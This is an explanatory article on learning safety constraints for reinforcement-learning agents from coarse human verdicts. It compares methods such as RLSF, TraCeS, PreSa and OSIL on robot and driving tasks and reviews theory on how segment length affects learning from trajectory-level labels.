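If the evaluator judges 10,000 drives instead of 100, and the car still runs the red light in 60% of them, A appears in 4,000 safe drives and 6,000 unsafe ones, so the estimate for A is still 0.4. More data from the same distribution makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

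More data does reduce errors caused by chance. If 40% of drives contain B, RLSF should clear A, but in a sample of ten drives there is about a one-in-six chance that six or more contain B. In a sample of 1,000, there is almost no chance that 600 or more do.

More data also helps if the agent becomes safer. Suppose the car runs the light in 60% of the first 1,000 drives the evaluator judges, and the policy then improves until the car does so in only 20%. After 334 more drives, A appears in more safe drives than unsafe ones, and RLSF labels A safe. Something like this probably happens during training, since each batch comes from the latest policy. But RLSF stops showing the evaluator trajectories that contain little new, so the evaluator may never see many of the later, safer drives. If the agent could avoid A, it might also learn to do so, and then there would be no new verdicts to correct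 the mistake.

In their slides for the paper, Chirra and colleagues say the method assumes that each safe state receives a "safe" label at least once. They add that only single-step segments guarantee this, but longer segments work in practice. In the example, A received 40 safe labels and still got the wrong cost, because with a cutoff of one half, a step needs at least as many safe labels as unsafe ones.

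The whole-drive verdicts contained enough information to show that A is harmless, because under the evaluator's rule a single safe drive that includes A proves it. The likelihood loss would reflect this, since it falls to zero when the classifier correctly rates A as certainly safe and B as certainly unsafe. RLSF loses that information when it copies the verdicts and applies its cutoff.

A lower cutoff would fix the example, since any value between 0 and 0.4 separates A from B. But an evaluator who sometimes misses a violation will also give real hazards some safe labels. A low cutoff would then treat some of those hazards as safe, so the errors would no longer all be cautious.

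One could also keep the inferred costs and correct the budget. In the example, every drive includes one safe step wrongly labelled unsafe, so a true budget of 25 unsafe steps corresponds to an inferred budget of 26. But the right correction depends on the policy, because some policies visit mislabelled steps more often than others. Someone would have to judge at least a few drives step by step to measure the right correction, and one that is too large would allow real violations.

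### How well the trained agents did

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks with simulated robots and on three driving tasks. In the two Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for going around a circle but must stay between two boundaries. Blocked Swimmer and Biased Pendulum also restrict where the robot may go. The cheetah, hopper and walker tasks limit speed to half of what an unconstrained robot reaches. In Goal and Push, a robot must reach a target or push a block to it without hitting obstacles.

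The table compares RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost function. The RLSF figures are averages over six runs, while those for the true cost function come from the best run only, which puts RLSF at a disadvantage. The last two columns show the percentage of unsafe steps for tasks with a budget of zero, and the average cost per episode for the other tasks.

| Task | One verdict per | Return, RLSF | Return, true cost | Safety, RLSF | Safety, true cost |
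|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | episode | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Car Circle | episode | 9.4 | 14.3 | 0.54% | 0.84% |
| Biased Pendulum | episode | 721 | 717 | 0% | 0% |
| Blocked Swimmer | episode | 16.1 | 22.6 | 0.01% | 3.91% |
| HalfCheetah | episode | 2,113 | 2,787 | 0.06% | 0.42% |
| Hopper | episode | 1,409 | 1,705 | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| Walker2d | episode | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% | 0.16% |
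| Point Goal | step | 24.7 | 26.2 | 35.1 (budget 40) | 34.2 |
| Car Goal | step | 24.3 | 27.4 | 41.3 (budget 40) | 41.7 |
| Point Push | step | 2.7 | 6.0 | 30.5 (budget 35) | 26.1 |
| Car Push | step | 1.5 | 3.1 | 27.7 (budget 35) | 20.5 |

These are good results for an algorithm that had no access to the cost function. Chirra and colleagues report that RLSF reached about 80% or more of the best true-cost run's return on seven of the 11 tasks, though the lowest of the seven, HalfCheetah, was at 76%. On six of the seven tasks with one verdict per episode, RLSF earned less reward than the best true-cost run, and on four of those six it also had fewer violations. Overestimated costs would produce this pattern, but so would comparing an average with a best run.

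The guarantee from Proposition 3 did not fully hold in practice. Point Circle has a budget of zero, and 1.9% of a 500-step episode is nine or ten unsafe steps. PPO-Lagrangian also took about two unsafe steps per episode with the true cost function, so RLSF's classifier may not have caused all of RLSF's unsafe steps.

Two baselines, like RLSF, had to rely on feedback. SIM, an existing method, imitates trajectories that are both safe and high in reward, and steers away from bad ones. Chirra and colleagues' variant, SDM, sorts trajectories by safety alone and treats reward separately. Both received a verdict on every trajectory the agent produced, on the order of ten thousand verdicts. Even so, neither beat RLSF on both reward and safety in any of the 11 tasks. In Blocked Swimmer, SDM earned over five times as much reward as RLSF, but 93% of its steps were unsafe. In HalfCheetah, SIM had no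 violations but earned about an eighth as much reward as RLSF.

The three driving tasks were a blocked road, a lane change, and overtaking on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. In these tasks, RLSF was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian given the true cost function.

The cost function that transferred to a four-legged robot on the Goal task was learned from step-by-step verdicts. Chirra and colleagues also transferred one that RLSF had learned from whole-episode verdicts on Point Circle. To make this possible, they gave the classifier only information about the task, such as the distance to the boundary, and withheld the robot's own speed and acceleration. The four-legged robot trained on the learned costs was unsafe in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for one trained on the true costs, and its return was 26% lower. Three runs of each are only mild evidence that the learned costs were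 too cautious, but they do show that costs learned from coarse verdicts can be useful for a second robot.

### Where RLSF still needed a verdict on every step

RLSF can use segments of any length, but the main experiments used only whole episodes or single steps. Seven tasks had one verdict per episode. The other seven, including all three driving tasks, had one verdict per step, so no step verdicts were replaced in those tasks.

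Chirra and colleagues give different reasons for judging the two groups of tasks step by step. In driving, an untrained policy was so unsafe that nearly all long segments would have been unsafe, leaving the classifier almost no safe examples to learn from. In Goal and Push, the obstacles are small and the robot touches them only briefly, so a whole-episode verdict makes it hard to find the few steps responsible. When the researchers varied the segment length, RLSF overestimated costs much more in Point Goal than in Point Circle, and performance in Point Goal dropped significantly.

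The budget may also be part of the reason. All seven tasks with whole-episode verdicts had a budget of zero, so a successful agent would produce mostly safe episodes. Point Goal has a budget of 40, and the trained agent still incurred an average cost of 35 per episode. The evaluator judges an episode unsafe if any step is unsafe, so many whole-episode verdicts would probably remain unsafe even after successful training. RLSF would then have few safe episodes from which to learn which steps are harmless.

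Judging each segment once would take far less human effort than judging every step. For Point Circle, the evaluator gave about 890 verdicts, one on each 500-step episode. For Point Goal, the evaluator judged 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, or about 7.9 million steps. Judging each of those steps separately would take roughly 1,750 hours, or about 220 eight-hour days, at the 0.8 seconds per observation that Saunders and colleagues measured in Pong. At the 0.1 seconds that Xu and colleagues assumed for very simple judgements, it would still take about 220 hours.

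Nobody spent this time, because the evaluator was simulated in all 14 tasks. The slides by Chirra and colleagues list experiments with people as future work.

Point Goal required almost 9,000 times as many verdicts as Point Circle, but only 18 times as many steps of viewing. The same pattern holds across all 14 tasks. If every episode ran to its full length, the seven tasks with coarse verdicts required about 16,700 verdicts on 15.8 million steps, while the seven with step verdicts required 22.8 million verdicts, one for each step. At the viewing and answering speeds assumed earlier, a person judging the seven tasks with coarse verdicts would spend about 440 hours watching episodes and only nine hours answering.

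### Later tests of RLSF

Low and colleagues later ran the published RLSF code on eight simulated robot tasks, each with a cost budget of 25. In five of them, RLSF's average cost was below 6. In four of those five, it also earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs, which again looks like excessive caution. In one car task, RLSF went over budget, with an average cost of 33.8 and a standard deviation of 41.7 across eight runs.

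These tests weren't quite fair to RLSF, because the labelling script followed a different rule. It labelled the trajectory every 20 steps, and the label changed to "unsafe" only once the total cost so far had exceeded the budget. The script therefore labelled some unsafe steps safe, which RLSF assumes can't happen, and labelled harmless steps late in a bad episode unsafe. The tests also used much more feedback than the original experiments. The walking robot task took about 15,200 labelled trajectories with 50 labels on each, or about 760,000 labels. Chirra and colleagues had used about 4,170 verdicts for a similar task.

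Low and colleagues also tried RLSF with a real person. An annotator labelled each HalfCheetah trajectory according to whether the robot fell over within 150 steps. After training on 100 of these labels per run, the robot stayed upright in 15 of 30 test trajectories. This result is modest, but 100 labels is far fewer than the about 4,100 that the simulated evaluator gave for the original HalfCheetah task.

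## Can the safety budget also be learned from coarse judgements?

RLSF infers which steps are unsafe, but designers still have to set how many unsafe steps a drive may contain. It also treats all unsafe steps as equally bad, so clipping a kerb counts as much as hitting a cyclist. A passenger could probably say that a drive was too rough, but not that the limit was 25 rough steps. Low and colleagues designed TraCeS for this situation. The evaluator only says whether a drive stayed within tolerance, and nobody has to specify how unsafe each step is or where the limit lies.

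A network can learn both a cost for each step and a budget to compare the total with, but many combinations of costs and budget fit the same verdicts. If every drive has 100 steps, adding 1 to the cost of each step and 100 to the budget changes none of the verdicts. Low and colleagues tried this approach as a baseline on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden budget of 25, and the agents went over budget on seven of them. On a hopping task, the average cost was 284. They suspect that the ambiguity partly caused this.

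### From one verdict to a cost for each step

TraCeS estimates a probability instead. Let Sₜ be the estimated probability that the drive is still acceptable after step t. The credit of a step is the factor by which it changes this probability:

q₁ = S₁, and qₜ = Sₜ / Sₜ₋₁ for later steps

When we multiply the credits, everything cancels except the last term:

q₁ × q₂ × … × q_H = S₁ × (S₂/S₁) × … × (S_H/S_H₋₁) = S_H

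S_H is the probability that the evaluator accepts the whole drive. A single verdict at the end is therefore enough to train on, although the model produces a number for every step. Taking minus the logarithm of each credit turns the product into a sum of costs. Here is a made-up drive with four steps:

| Step | What the car does | Probability still acceptable | Credit | Cost (−log credit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
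| 1 | Pulls out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | Follows a van closely | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Cuts in front of a bus | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 4 | Cruises | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0 |

The costs add up to about 1.7, which is −log 0.18. Cutting in front of the bus gets most of the cost, and following the van gets a little. Step 4 gets no cost because it didn't make rejection more likely, even though the evaluator will probably reject the drive. RLSF would have copied the "unsafe" verdict to all four steps.

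The credits come from a neural network that reads each drive in order and keeps a short summary of the steps so far. Training adjusts the network until the products of the credits match the verdicts. A step that is also common in accepted drives ends up with a credit near 1. Because of the summary, the same step can get different credits in different drives, so TraCeS could in principle give a credit near 1 to a step where the car is out of its lane because of a pothole it has just passed.

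TraCeS uses the likelihood loss that was unstable when Chirra and colleagues tried it on long segments. Low and colleagues keep each step's log credit at or above −7, so one step can't cut the probability by more than a factor of about 1,100. They also train the network on labelled recordings before the agent starts learning, and give it verdicts partway through each trajectory. These measures seem to have been enough, since training was stable on episodes of 1,000 steps.

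The inferred costs depend on the evaluator's tolerance as well as on how dangerous each step is. If the evaluator tolerates 25 unsafe steps, a perfect estimator would keep the probability at 1 for the first 25 and drop it to 0 at the 26th, which would get all the cost. In the experiments, the inferred cost usually peaked near the point where the total crossed the budget. Low and colleagues therefore don't claim to recover the true cost function. One drawback is that changing the tolerance requires new verdicts, whereas a designer using RLSF can tighten the budget without any.

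### A drive that can't become safe again

TraCeS caps each credit at 1, so the probability of still being acceptable can never rise. This suits violations that nothing can undo, such as Low and colleagues' examples of crashing, entering a forbidden region and exceeding a cumulative budget.

Under some reasonable rules, behaviour that is unsafe at one point can become acceptable later. Suppose a car may spend up to 5% of a drive out of its lane. Two steps out of lane in the first 20 is 10%, which is too much, but if the car then stays in its lane, those two steps are only 2% by step 100. Evaluators can also change their minds. Someone who objects to a swerve may accept it a moment later, on seeing that the car was avoiding a dog.

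Where the assumption holds, it saves a lot of work. In the main experiments, a script gave 20 to 50 verdicts per trajectory rather than one, but these verdicts can switch from "safe" to "unsafe" only once. A person could therefore provide them all by watching the recording, pressing a button when the drive became unacceptable, and stopping there.

### From credits to a constraint

TraCeS requires at least a share d of a policy's drives to be acceptable, instead of limiting the policy's average cost. Each verdict on a drive is therefore a direct sample of the quantity being constrained. Low and colleagues set d to 0.9.

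Standard algorithms need a sum of costs rather than a product of credits. Jensen's inequality provides one, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

log E[ q₁ × … × q_H ] ≥ E[ log q₁ + … + log q_H ]

It is therefore enough to require

E[ Σₜ −log qₜ ] ≤ −log d

This has the same form as the constraint in a constrained Markov decision process. The cost of a step is −log qₜ, and the budget is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. TraCeS passes both to PPO-Lagrangian, which RLSF also uses.

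The replacement is more cautious than the original requirement. Suppose the estimator gives good drives a 99% chance of being acceptable and bad drives a 1% chance. With d at 0.9, the original requirement would allow about 9% of drives to be bad, but the version with logarithms allows only about 2%. Neither version helps if the estimator rates a dangerous drive as acceptable.

Someone still has to choose d, but that is easier than choosing a budget because "nine drives out of ten" means the same thing in every task. In tests on four tasks, values of d from 0.8 to 0.99 gave broadly similar results, while at 0.5 the average cost was over 25 on all four.

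### How well TraCeS kept to a hidden budget

Agents trained with TraCeS had average costs below 25 on all 12 tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded 25 on five of them, even though it had the true costs and budget. On 11 tasks, TraCeS earned between 79% and 99% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward, and on the hopping task it earned more.

Low and colleagues also raised the hidden budget to 50 on four tasks. The average costs at least doubled but stayed under the new limit, between 38.9 and 49.9. I think this is the best evidence that TraCeS learns the budget from the verdicts. Even with the larger budget, three of the four agents earned less reward than they had with a budget of 25.

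The results are more mixed on the four running tasks, where episodes last 1,000 steps. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on two of them. On the other two, RLSF was both safer and more successful:

| Task | Reward, TraCeS | Reward, RLSF | Cost, TraCeS | Cost, RLSF | Labelled trajectories, TraCeS | Labelled trajectories, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,885 | 2,221 | 19.5 | 5.8 | 4,657 | 9,036 |
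| Hopper | 1,611 | 1,578 | 17.1 | 20.4 | 2,993 | 6,690 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,373 | 2,469 | 22.4 | 0.5 | 2,749 | 4,349 |
| Walker2d | 2,211 | 2,798 | 24.1 | 0.3 | 5,735 | 15,227 |

TraCeS used far fewer labelled trajectories on all four tasks. When Low and colleagues limited it to 1,000 labelled trajectories, its average cost was still below 25 on all 12 tasks, although the walking robot earned a quarter less reward. Watching 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps takes about 28 hours at the tenth of a second per step assumed earlier. These counts exclude the labelled recordings used before training. Without those recordings, agents tested on four tasks stayed within budget but earned less reward.

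TraCeS did worse with a single verdict at the end of each trajectory. After 5,000 verdicts, two of four agents were within budget, one was slightly over at 26.6, and HalfCheetah's cost averaged 50.8, with very large variation between runs. So TraCeS can learn from one verdict per trajectory, but its good results come from judgements of roughly when each trajectory became unacceptable.

In the small experiment with a human annotator, the robot trained with TraCeS stayed upright in 20 of 30 test trajectories, compared with 15 of 30 for the one trained with RLSF. This is encouraging, but with so few trajectories the difference could easily be chance. The experiment also doesn't test the main idea, because a robot either falls or it doesn't, so the annotator never had to judge whether many small faults added up to too much. A person almost certainly can't tell 25 unsafe steps from 26 in a 1,000-step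 recording, as a script can.

### Asking all the questions in advance

TraCeS and RLSF need an evaluator throughout training because the agent keeps producing new behaviour. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) describes PreSa, which learns from a fixed set of recordings. The evaluator gives three answers for each pair of segments: which one did the task better, and whether each one is safe or unsafe.

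PreSa learns neither a cost function nor a budget. It starts with a reference policy, π_ref, that imitates all the recordings, and scores a segment by how much more likely the new policy π is to take the same actions:

score = β × Σₜ log [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here β is a constant. If a segment scores above average, PreSa treats this as a prediction that the segment is safe. Training fits the policy to the evaluator's preferences while requiring these predictions to match the safety labels with an average probability of at least δ, typically 0.9 or 0.95. In effect, the policy learns to repeat actions from safe segments and avoid actions from unsafe ones. An "unsafe" label makes every action in the segment less likely, including the harmless ones, so PreSa depends on those harmless actions also appearing in safe segments.

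The labels encode the tolerance for unsafe steps. In the simulated experiments, a script scaled the budget to the length of the segment. With a budget of 20 unsafe steps in 200, a 64-step segment may contain 6. If every segment passes, so does the whole trajectory, but the reverse isn't true. A trajectory with 12 unsafe steps in a row and no others is well within budget, yet the segment that contains them fails. A person labelling segments would have to apply the same scaling intuitively.

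Gong and colleagues report that PreSa kept the average cost within budget on 22 of 29 robot tasks in two simulators, and on all nine tasks in a separate driving simulator. An adaptation of Safe RLHF, which learns reward and cost functions first and then trains a policy on them, stayed within budget on 10 of the 29. PreSa exceeded the budget on three of the five tasks with a speed limit, and on two of those three the cost was four to six times the budget.

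A much simpler baseline, which imitated only the trajectories whose total cost was within budget, did about as well. It was safe on 23 of the 29 tasks, and its average reward was higher than PreSa's in both simulators. Gong and colleagues class it as having access to the true costs, but it uses them only to sort the trajectories, so one safe-or-unsafe judgement of each trajectory would be enough. This suggests that when many good trajectories have already been recorded, the preferences and segment labels may not justify the extra questions.

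### How many pairs PreSa needed

Gong and colleagues varied the number of pairs on the eight tasks in one simulator. In the table, a cost of 1 means the agent used exactly its budget.

| Pairs of segments | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 2.01 | 2 of 8 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 1.09 | 6 of 8 |
| 2,000 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 7 of 8 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 5 of 8 |
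| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 7 of 8 |

A hundred pairs were clearly too few. Five hundred gave most of the benefit, and the differences beyond 2,000 look like noise. At the viewing and answering speeds assumed earlier, a person would need about 52 hours to judge 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments, about 10 hours for 2,000 pairs, and under three hours for 500.

Segment length made less difference. On the seven tasks long enough for all three lengths, the average cost was 1.05 with segments of 32 steps, 0.91 with 64 and 0.90 with 128. The effect varied by task. On one drone task, behaviour became steadily safer with longer segments, while a four-legged robot was within budget at 32 and 64 steps but over it at 128. For the same number of pairs, 128-step segments take four times as long to watch as 32-step ones.

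Skipping pairs in which the better performer was unsafe saves effort but appears to make the agent worse, even though nobody wants it to copy that behaviour. When Gong and colleagues removed these pairs, along with those in which both segments were unsafe, the average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. Some of this may be due to the smaller amount of data, because most segments in some tasks were unsafe. Still, people apparently need to say which of two dangerous drives made better progress.

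Gong and colleagues also collected feedback from real people on two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. To stop one kind of answer from influencing another, they collected each kind in a separate pass, so they had to show the same segments several times. Human evaluators then judged 87% of PreSa's drives safe at the intersection and 83% at the U-turn, compared with 70% and 55% for the adaptation of Safe RLHF.

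Another policy was trained only on overall preferences, with people weighing progress and safety together and giving one answer per pair. Its drives were safe 80% of the time on one task and 73% on the other. PreSa had two or three more safe drives out of 30 on each task. Separate safety labels may be better, but this is weak evidence for asking people three questions instead of one.

### Preferences that mix safety with other aims

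*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* also starts from overall preferences. Many people compare segments, without labelling anything as safe or unsafe. The paper assumes that these people have different goals but all dislike the same unsafe behaviour. One person might want the robot to run fast and another might want it to stand still, but neither wants it to enter a forbidden area.

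A penalty K for each unsafe step represents the shared dislike. Suppose each person's own goals add or subtract at most R per step. Two trajectories of L steps can then differ by at most 2LR on those goals. If K is larger than 2LR, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and a reward model trained on enough of their comparisons will also rank safe trajectories above unsafe ones.

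This condition becomes harder to meet as trajectories get longer. With R equal to 1, the penalty must exceed 200 for 100 steps and 2,000 for 1,000 steps. The condition requires that no amount of progress over the entire trajectory can make up for a single unsafe step. This approach therefore assumes a safety budget of zero rather than learning the budget. A budget of zero seems plausible for hitting a pedestrian, but not for driving slightly too close.

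Another weakness of a single reward model is that it also learns the goals of whoever contributed the most comparisons. In one test, the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others and preferred a robot that stood still. The learned reward favoured safe trajectories but also overrated standing still, which would hinder a later task that required running.

The proposed method learns a set of skills, each matching what one kind of user prefers, then trains a separate policy to switch between them on a new task, using only that task's reward. Because every skill avoids what all the users disliked, combinations of skills should mostly be safe. In simulated tasks, this greatly reduced safety costs and achieved rewards comparable to those of agents trained with the true safety signal. If it works with real crowds, people's answers on old tasks could make new tasks safer without further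 judging.

### A handful of bad examples

A person might be able to avoid comparisons altogether by supplying a few examples of what not to do. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts with a large pool of recordings that all show the task done well but vary in safety. It adds a small set showing the task done well but very unsafely, such as drivers running red lights.

OSIL trains a cost model to give the bad recordings a higher total cost than recordings from the pool. Some recordings in the pool are just as dangerous, so this comparison is sometimes wrong, but it is right on average. The policy then imitates the pool while avoiding actions that lead to high predicted costs. OSIL needs no reward function, because every recording in the pool shows the task done well.

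On six simulated tasks, OSIL was about as safe as an algorithm trained with the true rewards and costs. On one navigation task, Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of bad recordings from 50 to 5. The results got gradually worse, because fewer examples cover fewer kinds of danger, but OSIL still did better than the other methods they tested.

Fifty examples is far fewer than the thousands of verdicts that RLSF and TraCeS need. But Burnwal and colleagues picked theirs from an existing dataset, and in other settings a person may first have to find them. If one recording in 100 is bad enough, finding 50 means looking through about 5,000. Needing only 50 examples does save human effort when they are collected automatically, as with traffic offences caught on camera or crashes that trigger a sensor.

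OSIL doesn't learn the budget either. Its bad examples are, by definition, far beyond what is acceptable, so they show which direction is dangerous but not where the limit lies. The designers choose a penalty weight that sets how much safety matters compared with imitation.

| Method | What a person does | What it assumes | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraCeS (Low and colleagues) | Says whether a trajectory has become unacceptable, ideally at several points | Violations are irreversible and the evaluator is consistent | 12 simulated tasks with scripted verdicts; one small test with a human annotator |
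| PreSa (Gong and colleagues) | Compares two segments on progress and labels each safe or unsafe | The recordings contain enough safe and unsafe behaviour | 38 simulated tasks with scripted answers; two driving tasks with real people |
| Skills from crowds (*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*) | Says which of two segments is better overall | Everyone shares the same strict safety rules | Simulated robots and a small language-model-style task |
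| OSIL (Burnwal and colleagues) | Supplies a few very unsafe recordings | A large pool of successful recordings exists and is safer on average | 6 simulated tasks, with recordings picked from an existing dataset |

TraCeS, PreSa and OSIL all replace the budget with another setting, and a poor choice can undo the benefit. When Gong and colleagues lowered PreSa's setting, δ, from 0.95 to 0.85, its average cost on the eight tasks rose from 0.81 to 1.68 times the budget. They could measure this because the simulator provided the true cost. Without it, someone would have to judge new drives from each trained policy to find out which setting was safe, and the label counts above don't include that work.

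## How finely should feedback be divided?

RLSF and PreSa both accept segments of different lengths, and in tests the effect of length varied by task. Theorists have asked more generally how much worse a learning algorithm performs when each piece of feedback covers more steps. Some have proved that one label per trajectory is almost as good as one per step, and others that it can be exponentially worse, mostly because they make different assumptions about the label. They write about rewards, but a safety cost can be treated as a negative reward.

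### A thumbs up for a long segment

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, an evaluator gives a thumbs up or down to each of m equal segments of an episode. The paper measures learning by regret, the reward that the agent misses during training because it isn't yet following the best policy. If the best policy earns V* per episode on average, and the policy used in episode i earns Vᵢ, the regret after K episodes is

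Regret(K) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K)

For the algorithms in the paper, regret grows roughly with √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks as training goes on.

The evaluator's answers are partly random. If a segment's total reward is x, the probability of a thumbs up is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This function, the sigmoid, rises steeply around x = 0 and flattens out on both sides. On the flat parts, a better segment is barely more likely to get a thumbs up than a worse one.

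Suppose a drive has 1,000 steps and each step scores between −0.01 and 0.01. A very good policy scores 10 per drive and a slightly worse one scores 9. If the evaluator judges whole drives, it approves the two policies 99.995% and 99.988% of the time, and telling them apart would take a huge number of verdicts. If the evaluator judges tenths of a drive, the totals are 1 and 0.9, and the approval rates are 73.1% and 71.1%, a difference that is much easier to detect.

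The paper's upper limit on regret contains the factor

exp(H·r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a step can have. In the example, H·r_max is 10. The factor is about 148 for one segment, 12 for two, 1.65 for ten and 1.05 for a hundred. Ten segments therefore remove nearly all of the penalty.

A better algorithm can't avoid the exponential growth. The paper proves this with a family of problems much like the two policies above, in which good and bad actions both earn close to the maximum, so that nearly every long segment gets a thumbs up. On these problems, every algorithm's regret is at least roughly proportional to

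exp(H·r_max / 2m) × √(mK)

By this formula, an evaluator who gives one verdict per drive instead of ten would have to watch about 810 times as many drives, and give about 81 times as many verdicts, to get the same average loss per drive.

The √m in the formula penalises very short segments, because a shorter segment has a smaller total reward but the answer is about as random as for a longer one. In the example, the product is smallest at ten segments and about six times larger with a verdict on every step. This only hints at the best length, because the formula is a lower limit and simulations didn't show the penalty. When Liu and colleagues cut 24-step episodes into more and more segments, regret fell substantially, although the best number according to the formula would be two or three.

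The simulations in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* used 30,000 episodes of 100 steps, with r_max at 0.5. Regret rose steeply as the number of segments per episode fell from 20 to one. Over that range, the factor in the bound rises from 3.5 to about 72 billion. Regret itself could not grow that much, because 30,000 such episodes can lose at most three million units of reward. The bound therefore gives the right direction but is useless for predicting the size of the regret when segments are long.

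### Should the segments be equal?

Real driving has natural divisions, such as crossing an intersection or parking, and people may find these easier to judge than arbitrary clips. Liu and colleagues, whose October 2026 paper extends the analysis to problems with too many states to list, also let the algorithm choose where to cut each trajectory. In their bound, each segment of length ℓ adds

e^(ℓ·r_max) + 2 + e^(−ℓ·r_max)

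to a sum that drives the regret. This quantity grows faster and faster with ℓ, so for a fixed number of segments the sum is smallest when all have the same length. In the 1,000-step example, ten equal segments give a sum of 51. One segment of 550 steps and nine of 50 give 285, nearly all of it from the long one.

Equal segments also did best in simulations by Liu and colleagues, with four or six segments per episode, and regret was worst when one segment was very long. They don't know whether the bound's dependence on segment length is a property of the problem or of their method of proof. The bound doesn't account for how the choice of segments affects the evaluator. If cutting at the end of a manoeuvre makes the answers more reliable, that could easily outweigh the disadvantage of modestly unequal segments.

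### Scores in place of verdicts

The number of segments hardly matters if the evaluator reports each segment's total reward as a number. Both papers prove that regret then grows with √(HK) and depends only logarithmically on m, the number of segments. More segments give the algorithm more scores, but each score covers fewer steps and gives less information about the whole episode, so the two effects cancel out. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, regret varied only mildly with the number of segments.

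This result assumes that each step adds its own small random error to the total, so that scores for short segments are more precise than scores for long ones. Errors might add up this way for a sensor, but they probably don't for a person who watches 1,000 steps and gives a score out of ten. If they don't, the scores for long segments would be worse than the theory assumes.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) reach a similar conclusion for algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recordings. They show that learning from a single total reward for each trajectory is no harder than learning from a reward for every step, except for factors that are polynomial in the number of steps, H. Their algorithm estimates step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then runs an ordinary learning algorithm using those estimates.

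Jia and colleagues show that errors in rating single steps can't go undetected if different trajectories pass through the same states. Within one trajectory, errors can cancel. If the algorithm rates one step too high and another too low by the same amount, the total is still right. But suppose many drives pass through the same crossroads, with various routes before and after it. If the errors before the crossroads varied from drive to drive, the same errors after it couldn't cancel all of them, so some totals would be wrong.

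The recordings must also contain the actions that the new policy will take. Jia and colleagues measure this by a coverage ratio, C, which is the largest factor by which the new policy uses any action in any state more often than the recordings do. Their error bound is proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

where n is the number of trajectories. If the recordings choose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, every single action appears half the time, so C is at most 2. Any particular sequence of 20 actions appears about once in a million trajectories. Earlier analyses implied that learning from totals might require covering whole sequences, and Jia and colleagues prove that covering single actions is enough.

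A polynomial bound can still be large. For a fixed error, this one allows the number of trajectories to grow with H³, which is a billion when H is 1,000. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a more exact estimate of the number needed. With one noisy total per trajectory, an algorithm needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best policy's reward, and no algorithm can do better in general. With step rewards, the corresponding lower limit is H³/ε².

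In the worst case, replacing step rewards with totals can therefore multiply the number of trajectories by H. Each trajectory then has one label instead of H, so a person gives about the same number of labels but has to watch H times as much behaviour.

The extra factor of H seems to conflict with the finding that the number of segments hardly affects scores. A likely explanation is that Ren and Xie allow noisier labels. Their label can be any random number between 0 and H with the right average, so its typical error can be as large as H. If each step adds an independent error, the typical error of the total is only about √H.

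### A lock with thirty dials

A safety verdict usually isn't the sum of scores for individual steps. Under the rule that Chirra and colleagues use, a drive is safe only if every step is safe. Ren and Xie study the corresponding rule for success, in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, and find that learning can then require on the order of 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps in each trajectory.

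Ren and Xie's hard case is like a lock with H dials, each with two positions. The recordings are random attempts to open it, and the only label is whether the lock opened. With 30 dials, a random attempt succeeds about once in a billion tries, and their bound requires more than 268 million attempts for even modest performance. Good coverage of each dial doesn't help, since the recordings already have each dial in the right position half the time.

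A label for each dial would reveal the combination after one attempt, while a count of the correct dials would take at most 31 well-chosen attempts. The result is therefore compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the label is a total.

The lock is a worst case because almost every attempt gets the same verdict. Driving would be similar only if nearly every drive were unsafe, which can happen early in training. Chirra and colleagues gave this as their reason for judging their driving tasks step by step. But if each of 30 steps has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, about 74% of segments are safe, and a single verdict on each of those shows that all 30 steps were safe.

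### A label on one step in every k

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how far from the end of a process a mistake can be and still be identified from the final result alone. The examples include a semiconductor wafer that fails its final test after dozens of production steps and a chain of reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step. Emadi describes this with a number η between 0 and 1, the largest share of the difference that survives one step. After H − t further steps, at most η^(H−t) of it is left. With n final results, the algorithm can evaluate steps no further from the end than roughly

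H_crit = ln(n·Δ²) / ln(1/η)

where Δ² measures how different the good and bad cases are immediately after the step. With η at 0.9 and Δ² at 0.1, a million results reach back about 110 steps. A thousand results, which is a more realistic number for human judges, reach back 44. Doubling the number of results adds only six or seven steps.

The remedy is to label some of the intermediate steps. Emadi's scheme labels every k-th step (a checkpoint) as valid or invalid. The label applies only to that step, not to the whole segment of k steps. Each checkpoint gives new evidence about the steps just before it, so the hardest step to evaluate is the one furthest from the next checkpoint. If every step blurs the evidence equally, evenly spaced checkpoints protect best against the worst case. Where some steps blur it more, checkpoints should be closer together.

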